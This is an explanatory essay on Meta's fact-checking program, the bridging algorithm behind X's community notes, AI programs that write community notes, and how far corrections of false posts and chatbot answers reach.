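# What platform fact-checking teaches about correcting errors in AI model outputs

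## How platforms correct posts and how AI models come to say false things

In platform fact-checking, people outside a social media company judge whether posts on its service are true, and the company shows their corrections to users who see those posts. Facebook, now part of Meta, began doing this on a large scale in December 2016, when it started sending suspect stories to independent fact-checking organisations. A second system has developed since 2021, in which volunteer users write and rate short notes. Ten years of corrections have produced considerable evidence about how many false posts they reach, how quickly they arrive and whom readers trust to write them. AI chatbots now answer many of the questions that people used to take to a search engine, and some of those answers are false. Whether the evidence about posts also applies to chatbot answers depends on how correction works in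 each case and on what causes chatbots to give false answers.

### One post in the third-party fact-checking program

On 4 January 2025, days after a deadly attack in New Orleans, a Facebook post claimed that "a second attack in New Orleans has been uncovered, police are searching". PolitiFact, an American outlet that had worked with Facebook since its fact-checking program began, rated the claim False (Catalanello and Sanders, 2025).

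Meta's software does much of the work of finding such posts for fact-checkers to rate. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the signals include reports from users that a post is false and comments that express disbelief. Catalanello and Sanders also list the speed at which a post spreads and a keyword search that Meta runs during major news events. Meta may show a suspect post lower in the feed before anyone has reviewed it, based only on a prediction that it is false. Fact-checkers can also look for posts themselves.

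Fact-checkers decide which posts to check by applying their own editorial standards, within a scope that Meta sets (it exempted politicians' speech, for instance). Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* says that fact-checkers prioritise provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential. A rumour of a second attack easily fits this description, because the police can confirm or deny it and frightened people may act on it.

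The fact-checker then does ordinary reporting, which may mean calling sources, consulting public data or establishing where a picture came from. Lyons (2018), writing for Facebook in *Hard Questions*, explained that a single claim could take hours or even days. The fact-checker then chooses one of six ratings. Meta defines these in *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, but it does not change the ratings that fact-checkers give. "False" is for content with no basis in fact, such as a report of a disaster that never happened. "Altered" covers images, audio or video that someone has misleadingly edited or synthesised, with or without AI. "Partly False" covers content with some factual inaccuracies, and "Missing Context" covers content that implies a false claim without stating it. The other two ratings are "Satire" and "True".

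Along with the rating, the fact-checker publishes an article on its own website that lays out the evidence. The article is the only product of the process that exists outside Meta's platforms, so a search engine or an AI model can find it.

Once a fact-checker has rated a post, Meta handles the rest. It attaches a label that links to the fact-checker's article, notifies people who have already shared the post, and warns those who are about to. It sharply demotes posts rated False or Altered and demotes Partly False posts less. For posts rated Missing Context, it focuses on showing the fact-checker's information. It treats copies that its software finds to be identical or nearly identical the same way, which is a simple form of claim matching. Pages and accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content temporarily lose recommendations, reach and advertising income. Lyons gave the company's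 own figure in 2018, saying that a false rating reduces a story's future views by over 80% on average. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, pointed out in January 2026 that Meta has never disclosed exactly how the demotion works. Publishers can dispute a rating with the fact-checker, and a corrected post can regain its standing.

PolitiFact could not have taken the New Orleans post down at any point in this sequence. Catalanello and Sanders quote Meta's program description: "Fact-checkers do not remove content, accounts or Pages from Facebook." Meta itself removes falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting, under a separate policy. The distinction became important in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke of "too much censorship" while announcing the end of the American program. Neil Brown, president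 of the institute that owns PolitiFact, replied that "Meta always held the cards". Brown was right about who had the power to act. But fact-checkers can still influence penalties, because Meta publishes which penalty each rating brings. A fact-checker who chooses False over Missing Context does not decide whether to demote the post but can be fairly sure that a demotion will follow.

### The same post under community notes

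If the rumour had appeared a year later, its correction on Facebook would have depended on volunteers. According to *Community Notes*, Meta's description of the system, any reader can request a note from the menu beside a post. Contributors, who are adults with accounts more than six months old and in good standing, see these requests in a dedicated feed, but they can also choose posts that no one has flagged. A contributor writes a note of up to 500 characters, which must include a link to a source, and others rate it "helpful" or "not helpful". Meta's system publishes the note only if enough contributors who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful, a principle called bridging.

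A published note appears as a label at the bottom of the post and its reshares. The post's author cannot remove the note but can ask other contributors to review it. New ratings can hide or restore the note during the first two weeks, after which its status is fixed.

Meta does not demote a post for receiving a community note. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) calls the notes "an information layer rather than an enforcement mechanism". Mündges coordinates the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose members have an interest in the older program, but Meta also says that a note does not limit who sees a post or how widely it spreads. Nor does the process produce a formal verdict on the post. Contributors judge whether the note is helpful rather than whether the post is false, and they can judge an accurate note unhelpful.

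Meta has a smaller role under this system, but it still designs the rule for publication, decides who may contribute and removes notes that break its general content standards. Professional fact-checkers still have a role too, because a contributor writing about New Orleans would need a source to link to, and a fact-checker's article might well be the most convenient one. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, argued in September 2026 that notes often rely on fact-checking in this way, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

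### From 2016 to the Latin American test

Facebook said it used outside fact-checkers because it "cannot become arbiters of truth ourselves" (Mosseri, 2016, *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*). At first, when fact-checkers disputed a post, Facebook added a "disputed" flag and a link to the fact-checker's article, and could rank the post lower. By mid-2018 the program had 25 partners in 14 countries, and by April 2025 it had more than 90 organisations working in over 60 languages. Twitter, now X, introduced its volunteer system in 2021, according to TechCrunch's *Meta adds new features to Community Notes fact checks*. Twitter first called the system Birdwatch and later Community Notes.

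Zuckerberg announced on 7 January 2025 that Meta would drop the ten organisations it had contracted to check facts in the United States and adopt a system of notes like X's. Meta began testing the notes in March. On 7 April the first ones started to appear and the American fact-checking program closed. Xinhua's *Meta to officially abandon fact-checking program in U.S* (2025) quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan as saying there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers". Meta's reason for using notes is one it has given before, that it does not think it should be the arbiter of truth.

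Meta's professional fact-checking program continued outside the United States. Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many of its contracts there through the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 the company began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but not in Brazil, its largest market in the region. Users in those countries can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes during the test and fact-checking continues. LatamChequea (2026), the regional network of fact-checkers, says 14 organisations take part in Meta's program and has asked the company not to replace them. Meta has said it intends to replace them once it is confident that the notes work, but it has given no date. In late November 2026, its description of the system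 still listed the United States as the only country with a full launch.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that a developer has trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Training produces billions of numerical weights rather than a stored copy of the documents, and the model's knowledge is whatever those weights enable it to reproduce. The model will usually reproduce a fact correctly if thousands of pages repeat it, but may garble or omit one that appeared on a single page. The developer then trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which affect how it responds, including how often it outputs "I don't know". The texts, sample answers and ratings make up the model's training data, which includes nothing after a certain date.

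Suppose someone had asked a chatbot on 5 January 2025 whether there had been a second attack in New Orleans. No model's training data could have covered that week. Many chatbots use retrieval to answer such questions. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds passages from those pages to the model's input along with the question. The model then generates its answer as a continuation of that text. It can cite the passages and usually stays close to them, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the answer matches their content.

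A model learns some rules about when to decline to answer during training. The developer writes others into standing instructions that accompany every conversation, or builds them into filters that screen questions and answers. A refusal can still include some information. A cautious model asked about New Orleans, for example, might say that it can find no confirmation, give no verdict and refer the user to the police.

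False answers can come out of this process in at least four ways, and the differences matter for anyone who hopes to correct them.

Stale knowledge is information that used to be true. Without retrieval, a model whose training data end in 2024 will describe Meta's American fact-checking program as still running. Retrieval helps only if the retrieved pages are current. *How fact-checking works*, which Meta last updated on the day the program closed, opens with the statement that the company will end it "in the coming months". A model that relies on that line without accounting for the date above it will give an outdated answer and cite an official source for it.

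In other cases the source was false from the start. If a search for New Orleans brings up the rumour, or a website that has rewritten it as news, the model may summarise the page accurately and still mislead the user. Even without a search, a model can repeat falsehoods that are common enough in its training data.

An invented detail has no source. If a user asks for more about the supposed attack, a model may supply a street name or a statement from the police chief, because reports of attacks normally include them. Researchers usually call this hallucination. It is a particular problem for fact-checkers, who could not have checked a claim that nobody had made before the model generated it.

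The last kind, the misidentified image, is a picture linked to the wrong event. In the same week as the New Orleans rumour, PolitiFact checked a viral picture of a child whom police had supposedly found in Alabama, West Virginia and Georgia. If a user uploads the picture and asks where the child is, a model that draws on the circulating captions might name any of those places, while one that guesses from the picture's appearance might name somewhere else.

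### Where an outside correction could enter

Retrieval is the most direct way for a fact-check to correct a model's answers. A fact-checker publishes an article, the search engine finds it, and the model uses it in the answer. This does not require changing the model, and the correction can take effect as soon as the search engine has indexed the page. Retrieval suits errors caused by stale knowledge or false sources, and it can work for images if the system can match an upload to a picture that someone has already checked. It fails if the model does not search, if the article ranks below the rumour, or if the model finds the article but does not use it.

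Developers can also use corrections to decide when a model should refuse to answer. Fact-checkers might list claims that the evidence has not yet settled, or show that the model too often gives false answers to a certain kind of question, such as one about an attack in progress. The developer could then have the model withhold a verdict in those cases. This lets fact-checkers help prevent invented details without foreseeing each one. But the user learns nothing about what happened, and the model will also decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

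The last place a correction can enter is the training data. A developer can add fact-checks to the text a model learns from, turn them into sample answers, or pay fact-checkers to rate the model's output. Only this route changes the model's stored knowledge, and it is probably the best way to change a habit such as making up quotations. But it is slow, because a correction has to wait for the next round of training. It is also hard for outsiders to follow, because nobody can locate a particular fact-check in the model's weights.

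At all three points, the AI developer is in roughly the same position as Meta is with posts. Outsiders can supply a correction, but the company decides what to do with it. The difference is that the New Orleans post was public and stayed the same for everyone. Many people saw it, some of them could report it, PolitiFact could examine exactly what they had seen, and a label on it would reach every later viewer. A chatbot generates each answer anew, and usually only one person sees it, though when X users call the chatbot Grok into a public thread, its reply is a post like any other. The wording varies with the phrasing of the question, the earlier conversation, the search results at the time and the randomness developers build into word choice. In a private conversation, nobody else sees the answer to report it, there is no spread to slow, and a fact-checker who repeats the question may get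 a different answer. Correcting an answer afterwards helps one person at most. To help the next person who asks, the correction has to be made in the sources, the rules or the model before the chatbot answers them.

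## How community notes are chosen, and what happens when AI writes them

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write community notes, while volunteers still decide through their ratings which notes the public sees. X is therefore a large, working example of outsiders checking a model's output before it reaches readers. X publishes its notes, ratings and code, so researchers can rerun its decisions. The value of the volunteers' approval depends on the rule that turns their ratings into a decision.

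### The bridging formula

If a simple majority decided, the political side with more raters could publish the notes it liked and bury the rest. X's main algorithm tries to prevent this by estimating how much of each rating comes from the rater's viewpoint and setting that part aside. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

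predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain the terms:

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of the individual rater, which is above zero for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on one scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when both lie on the same side of zero and lowers it when they lie on opposite sides.
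- i_n is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint cannot explain.

The algorithm receives only the ratings, with no information about who is on the left or the right, and chooses the values that best predict those ratings. The resulting scale is still political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative f_n, while 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. In the other 12 countries they studied, the scale also followed the main political divide, which in Japan and Brazil partly concerned attitudes to elites.

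To be shown on X, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). It must also pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.

A small example shows what the threshold does. Suppose that μ is 0.3, that every rater has average leniency (i_u = 0), and that raters form two camps, one at f_u = +1 and the other at f_u = −1. Everyone in the first camp rates Note A as 1 and everyone in the second rates it as 0. The predictions match these ratings exactly when

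0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.2 and the note stays hidden. The equations don't include the size of each camp, so the result is the same even if 90 of 100 raters belong to the camp that liked the note.

Both camps give Note B an average of 0.8, for example if eight in every ten members chose "helpful" and two chose "not helpful". The average doesn't vary with viewpoint, so f_n is 0. Then 0.3 + i_n = 0.8, so i_n is 0.5 and X shows the note. If the first camp has 90 of the 100 raters, Note A has a higher average rating than Note B, 0.9 against 0.8, but still gets a lower i_n.

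The example ignores regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so when viewpoint and helpfulness could both explain a note's support, the algorithm tends to attribute it to viewpoint. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that contribute no helpfulness. By that calculation, Note B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. As an odd result, a "helpful" rating can lower a note's score if the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. X somewhat reduced the need for many ratings in late 2025, when it added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer.

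### Agreement without accuracy, and accuracy without agreement

The formula has no term for whether a note is true. X relies on raters to favor accurate notes. They often do, but they can also block an accurate note or approve a false one.

Suppose Note A correctly cites official figures against a claim by a presidential candidate, and the candidate's supporters rate it "not helpful". Its i_n is still 0.2, so readers never see it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a pattern consistent with this in 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025. In the United States, X showed 39.0% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, but only 6.0% of those about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% of those about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They conclude that the system fails "by design" on the most polarizing content. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they did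 not test whether the hidden political notes were accurate, and some may have deserved to be hidden.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that assessed the accuracy of notes about that year's American presidential election. The analysis found that 74% of the accurate notes were never shown on X. This figure does not measure partisan blocking alone, since many notes stay hidden because too few people rate them.

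Citing professional sources seems to help a note win approval from both left and right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that X showed 21.3% of American notes that cited professional fact-checks, compared with about 15% of all American notes. The rate was highest, at 26.9%, when the algorithm placed the note's author on the right. Contributors who cite fact-checks may also choose easier claims, so the citation may not explain the whole difference.

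Suppose Note B is false. It says that a video of a flood shows an earlier flood, and it links to a respectable article about the wrong river. Neither camp has a political reason to object, both rate it 0.8 on average, and X shows it. Requiring agreement between opponents filters out errors that one side is motivated to catch, but does little about errors that both sides miss.

Such notes seem to be rare in at least one field. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined to be accurate. Vaccines are a favourable case, though, because raters can compare a note with a large body of published research. They may have nothing to compare it with when the note is about a video posted an hour ago.

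### What raters do with the formula

The formula depends on the ratings volunteers submit, and they can choose which notes to rate. Wack and colleagues tested whether volunteers avoid the difficult ones. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines with proposed notes and asked 382 survey participants how hard each claim would be to check. X had shown notes on 9.3% of the posts that participants judged easiest to check and 5.0% of those they judged hardest. The rate was lowest, at 4.6%, for claims that were both hard to check and believable.

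Contributors wrote just as many notes for the hard claims, but those notes had fewer source links and received fewer ratings. A post's leading note received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each step up a five-point scale of difficulty. "Not helpful" ratings did not rise as "helpful" ratings fell, so people were not rating the notes rather than disagreeing with them. Wack and colleagues attribute this to reluctance to make an effort, which is plausible, but they did not observe effort directly. A rater who skips a technical claim may be sensibly declining to judge it. Whatever the motive, the system helps readers less with the falsehoods they are least able to recognize on their own.

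Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings and found that roughly 20% of raters had supplied 80% of them. They estimated each rater's politics from their ratings of notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, and found that the most active tenth of raters was markedly more polarized than the rest.

Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. Removing just ten of about 1.3 million raters hid 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that X had shown, or 3%. Some of those notes may have barely cleared the threshold and fallen below it simply because they had fewer ratings, so the result doesn't prove that the ten raters had pushed biased notes through.

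A note's verdict can also change after the public sees it. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Displaying a note set off a surge of new ratings. People whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author added "helpful" ratings, while people with opposing records added "not helpful" ones. In the formula, a note that began like Note B came to resemble Note A, and its i_n fell. Notes on posts about politics or health, or on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

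Some of these reversals may have been improvements, with new raters spotting a mistake that the first group missed. But Chuai and colleagues estimate that ratings from the opposing side account for a substantial part of the losses. Initial agreement between camps may therefore reflect only the people who happened to rate early.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 paper proposes a different way to decide when a note has enough support. In the backlog of notes that met all the main algorithm's other conditions but scored below 0.40, about a third had ratings good enough that they would pass if more of the same kind arrived. But of that third, 68.8% of the notes at least six months old had received no further ratings from established contributors after their third day.

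Under the proposal, X would compare a new note's ratings with those of notes it had already published, using four measures for each camp: how strongly its members supported the note relative to their usual generosity, how strongly they opposed it, how many rated it, and how many of those raters held views far from the centre. X would publish the note if it did at least as well on all eight measures as each of five earlier notes. A note would have to wait if a rejected note had ratings at least as good, if its total support was worth less than about eight typical ratings, or if one additional strongly negative rating would disqualify it. Because the rule compares only the strength and breadth of support, five notes about football could serve as precedents for one about vaccines.

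Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 105,019 notes, including 35,945 that X had left hidden, while X published 91,670. When both published a note, the rule would have done so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people X had shown notes at random. They rated the notes the rule added as helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X had published.

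A replay cannot show how people would have reacted to notes that were never displayed, and Chuai and colleagues' results suggest that this reaction matters a great deal. Even without that reaction, about a third of the added notes no longer met the rule once all their ratings were in, so X would need to keep rechecking them.

The proposal would also make accurate notes harder to block and false ones easier to promote. In Laprevotte's simulations, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's present system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. This change is worthwhile only if most notes are accurate, so the reliability of note writers becomes more important.

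### AI programs as note writers

An AI note writer is a program that an outside developer connects to X. It receives posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or by asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. It drafts notes, which are labeled as AI-written and go to the same vote as everyone else's. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for these programs. Before volunteers see its work, a new program must write 50 test notes, which automated tools check for working links and screen for abusive language and opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its record. If its helpful notes exceed its unhelpful ones by 10% of its recent total, it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may submit 500.

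Miller and colleagues, who work for X, describe the company's own note-writing program, the Community Writer. One model first estimates which posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X and either draft a note or decline to. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, repeat recent mistakes or cite a source that does not match the picture in the post. After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings. The company trained parts of this system on volunteers' past ratings.

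In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, but its notes received 22% of volunteers' ratings. These are X's figures for its own product, but they broadly agree with earlier outside work. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) examined 24 AI accounts for the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes stricter regulation of platforms. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X showed 18.0% of the notes from these accounts and 8.9% of human notes. Volunteers gave AI notes 304 ratings for each one X showed, and human notes 908.

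Purnell's comparison makes the AI accounts look somewhat better than it should. In about 18% of the human notes, the note writer considered the post not misleading and argued that it needed no correction. AI programs cannot submit such notes. Leaving them out would raise the human rate to 11% at most, so a clear gap would remain. But AI programs and people also choose different posts, and agreement is easier to reach on some posts than on others.

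In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer, ran it for three months from November 2025, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes. Timing seems to explain the difference. The AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, and when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The AI notes therefore received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the formula for choosing notes penalizes those with few ratings.

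Individual raters generally preferred the AI notes. Those near the political centre scored them about ten percentage points higher than human notes, although the advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still rated slightly higher. Raters were more likely to say the AI notes had good sources and less likely to call them argumentative. So the AI notes were probably more acceptable to a mixed group of raters, and a program that submitted them earlier could get more of them published.

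On posts that also had a note from someone else, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, partly because X now gives programs with good records access to posts with much less evidence of user demand, some of them within nine minutes of publication. AI saves time in writing notes, but people still vote on them, and the vote takes about as long as it does for human notes. Purnell found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict and human notes 6.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

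Both outside studies found that AI programs often correct posts that do not need correcting. In Purnell's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the note was unnecessary. One note accurately reported that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location. Other notes fact-checked jokes. Raters who disliked an AI note were no more likely to call it incorrect than raters who disliked a human one. This is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but the raters are volunteers and may miss the same errors in both.

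Volunteer raters catch some of the errors that models are prone to. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that said a September 2025 event happened "after Trump's presidency ended" or called the president a private citizen. These errors reflect outdated knowledge, which also affects chatbots, and raters kept the notes from appearing.

Another false note did damage without passing the vote. In October 2025, MSNBC posted video of a large crowd in Boston at that month's "No Kings" protest. An AI account named Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated the footage to 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but contributors can see drafts, and screenshots began to circulate. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually posted a correction.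 The vote cannot stop people from copying a draft that already looks like an official correction.

The same arrangement would be hard to apply to chatbots. X can hold back an AI note while hundreds of people consider it, but someone who asks a chatbot a question expects a reply in seconds. A developer could have people vote on a sample of answers, or on answers to very common questions, but not on every answer before it goes out.

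### Revising a draft with human help

With Collaborative Notes, X began in February 2026 to involve volunteers before a note was finished. An experienced contributor flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Others rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions produced this way by 5 May.

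The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions gained more. Some of the gain may come from a change in raters, because only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. The model adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized its sources, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgment. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing checkable, and about one in twenty objected to any use of AI in community notes.

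De and colleagues found that only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone. The gap may be smaller than it looks because X's data count each accepted revision as a new note, so a note that succeeded on its fifth version could count as four failures and one success. But collaborative notes did lack raters. Even with all versions combined, they had a median of five, compared with 23 for ordinary human notes. Most participants were veterans with strongly partisan records, which makes agreement harder to reach.

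The posts may also have been harder, since nobody had proposed any other note on 76.5% of them. Asking people to improve a model's draft does seem to produce a better draft, but it takes more of their scarce attention than rating a finished note does.

### Half the notes from a few accounts

X adopted community notes so that its users would write the corrections, but within a year of admitting AI writers, its own software was writing more notes than any other contributor. In the autumn of 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes shown publicly each day, by CJR's count. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's Community Writer, which runs under several accounts, wrote more than half by itself.

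In return, readers see many more corrections. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes X shows each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. They describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and Purnell found no clear fall in the number of notes people wrote up to March. However, later figures suggest that some AI notes have replaced human ones. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of shown notes in September, everyone else together produced about a tenth fewer than a year before. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months.

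The vote only partly corrects for this concentration. It protects readers from a writer with an obvious slant, since one camp would reject that writer's notes. But raters can only judge notes that someone or some program has written, and Indicator found that the AI accounts' choice of topics and languages reflects how their operators set them up. People still fill some of the gaps. In June, AI accounts wrote no notes on 30% of the posts that had a published note.

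Another risk is that notes written with the same model will share its mistakes, particularly errors that look plausible to both camps. A thousand human writers would make more mistakes in total, but probably not all the same one. The Community Writer drafts its notes with two versions of Grok, Li and Bakker used Grok to do the research for their program, and 2.6% of the human notes in their sample cited Grok as a source. If Grok misdates a video, the error could reach raters through several notes that appear independent.

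The available evidence suggests that AI writers have improved the supply of notes but have not made the vote a better test of truth. The improvement is worthwhile as long as people keep writing notes and outsiders can examine the largest programs. X has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, so researchers can inspect how it chooses posts and drafts corrections. They cannot do this for most of the other AI accounts, and X cannot either, according to CJR.

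## Reach: how much false content gets a correction

Professional fact-checkers and volunteers both leave many falsehoods uncorrected. How much they miss depends on which of three easily confused quantities one measures. The first, coverage, is the share of false claims that receive any correction. The second is the share of a corrected claim's copies that carry the correction, which may be all of them or only a few. Only some of the people who saw the falsehood will see the correction, and their share is the third quantity.

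Suppose ten false claims are circulating, each in 1,000 posts with equally large audiences. Program A checks nine of the claims but labels only the one post it examined for each. Program B checks one claim and labels 900 of the posts that repeat it. Both could truthfully report 90% coverage, A of the claims and B of the posts repeating the claim it checked, but A labels only nine of the 10,000 posts while B labels 900. If B's labels appear after 80% of the audience has seen the posts, only 1.8% of all views include a correction (10% × 90% × 20%).

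### How many claims anyone checks

Coverage is hard to measure because researchers often take their false claims from fact-checkers' archives, which contain only claims that someone has checked. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, instead used 135 false, misleading or uncorroborated narratives about the 2022 American midterm elections, which researchers had collected from Twitter while the narratives were spreading. They searched Google for fact-checks of each narrative and found at least one for 63 of them (47%). Those 63 accounted for 52% of the posts about the 135 narratives.

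The United States has more fact-checking organisations than any other country, so coverage elsewhere may well be lower. But the search rules were strict, so the share of narratives with some public correction was probably higher than 47%. An article counted only if it was labelled a fact-check, addressed the specific narrative and came from a source that the ratings site Media Bias Fact Check considered unbiased and highly credible. A local newspaper's account of events at a polling station would not have counted.

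Popularity made little difference. Fact-checkers covered 54% of the narratives that spread fastest in their first day and 45% of the rest. The type of claim mattered more. Fact-checkers covered all nine narratives about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. Wack and colleagues think fact-checkers understandably prefer easily disproved claims over first-person accounts. A fact-checker can compare a claim about vote totals with official records, but has to find witnesses to check one voter's story of being turned away. Fact-checkers covered right-leaning narratives more often than left-leaning ones, though this gap shrank once the researchers controlled for the type of claim.

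Fact-checkers also repeated one another's work. The search found 164 fact-checks for the 63 narratives, and Wack and colleagues attribute the duplication partly to competition for readers. Fact-checkers might have covered more of the other 72 narratives with the same effort if they had coordinated better.

### Written notes and published notes

The best-known figure for community notes measures the share of submitted notes that get published, not the share of false content that gets a correction. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analysed 1.76 million notes submitted to X between January 2021 and March 2025, and found that X had published fewer than 10% of them. The publication rate for English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the rate for Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. In early 2025, about 17% of English notes and 15% of Spanish ones had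 no ratings. Meta's publication rate was similar in its first year. According to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*, the company said in 2025 that it had published 6% of the notes written on its platforms.

The publication rate can understate coverage, because several contributors may write notes on one post and some notes argue that a post needs no correction. It can also overstate coverage, because it leaves out false posts on which nobody wrote a note. If contributors wrote only 100 notes a year and X published 90 of them, the publication rate would be 90%, but almost every false post would go uncorrected.

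Readers' requests for notes give some idea of what contributors miss. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, compared 558,190 notes written on X in the year to May 2025 with an equal number of requests. The posts that readers wanted checked averaged 4.8 million views, against 2.2 million for the posts on which contributors wrote notes. Part of this gap arises because the study counted each request separately, so a post that drew hundreds of requests could enter the average many times, and widely seen posts draw more requests. A request also doesn't establish that a post is false.

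Pilarski and Pröllochs estimate that seeing readers' requests for notes raised the rate at which X's most successful note writers wrote notes by about 32%. X showed the requests only to these writers, and only when a post had drawn enough requests, which happened for 6.7% of the posts with at least one.

### The same falsehoods on Instagram and X

A more direct test is to take posts that professionals have already found false and see how many carry a note. Mantzarlis (2026) did this for Indicator in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, using posts that the American bureau of the French news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without a note included a misleading video about the safety of a childhood vaccine, a claim that nicotine can cure neurological disorders and an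 accusation of fraud in New York's mayoral election.

Meta replied that it now puts community notes on twice as many posts a day as it labeled under its American fact-checking program. It added that its system is newer than X's and needs time to become established.

Both statements can be true. Meta counts all the posts it labels, while Mantzarlis measured the share of a particular set of falsehoods that received a label. Volunteers could be correcting many posts that AFP would never have looked at. The test also favours professional fact-checking, because AFP chose the posts. When AFP was rating American posts for Meta, its verdict of False would itself have triggered a label, so close to 100% of these posts would have been labelled. A sample chosen by volunteers would put the professionals at a similar disadvantage.

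The 3.0% still helps show how far volunteer notes can replace professional fact-checks. AFP often checks claims about health or voting, where a false belief can do harm, and volunteers on Instagram have hardly begun to cover these subjects. X's higher figure suggests that a mature system does better, but about four-fifths of the posts AFP checked there still have no note.

### One correction, many copies

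Most of the labels in Meta's professional program come from claim matching, software that extends a fact-checker's rating to copies of a post. Meta labeled over 17 million pieces of Facebook content in the EU between July and December 2025, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation. The corrections came from over 120,000 articles by fact-checkers, an average of about 140 labeled items per article.

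That average has varied a great deal. In the second half of 2023, Meta used over 140,000 articles to label over 67 million items on Facebook in the EU, or roughly 480 per article. A year later, it reported over 27 million items from over 150,000 articles, or about 180 per article. The amount of fact-checking barely changed, but the number of labels fell by about 60%. There may have been fewer copies to find, or Meta may have changed how it matches or counts them. The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to how much work fact-checkers do.

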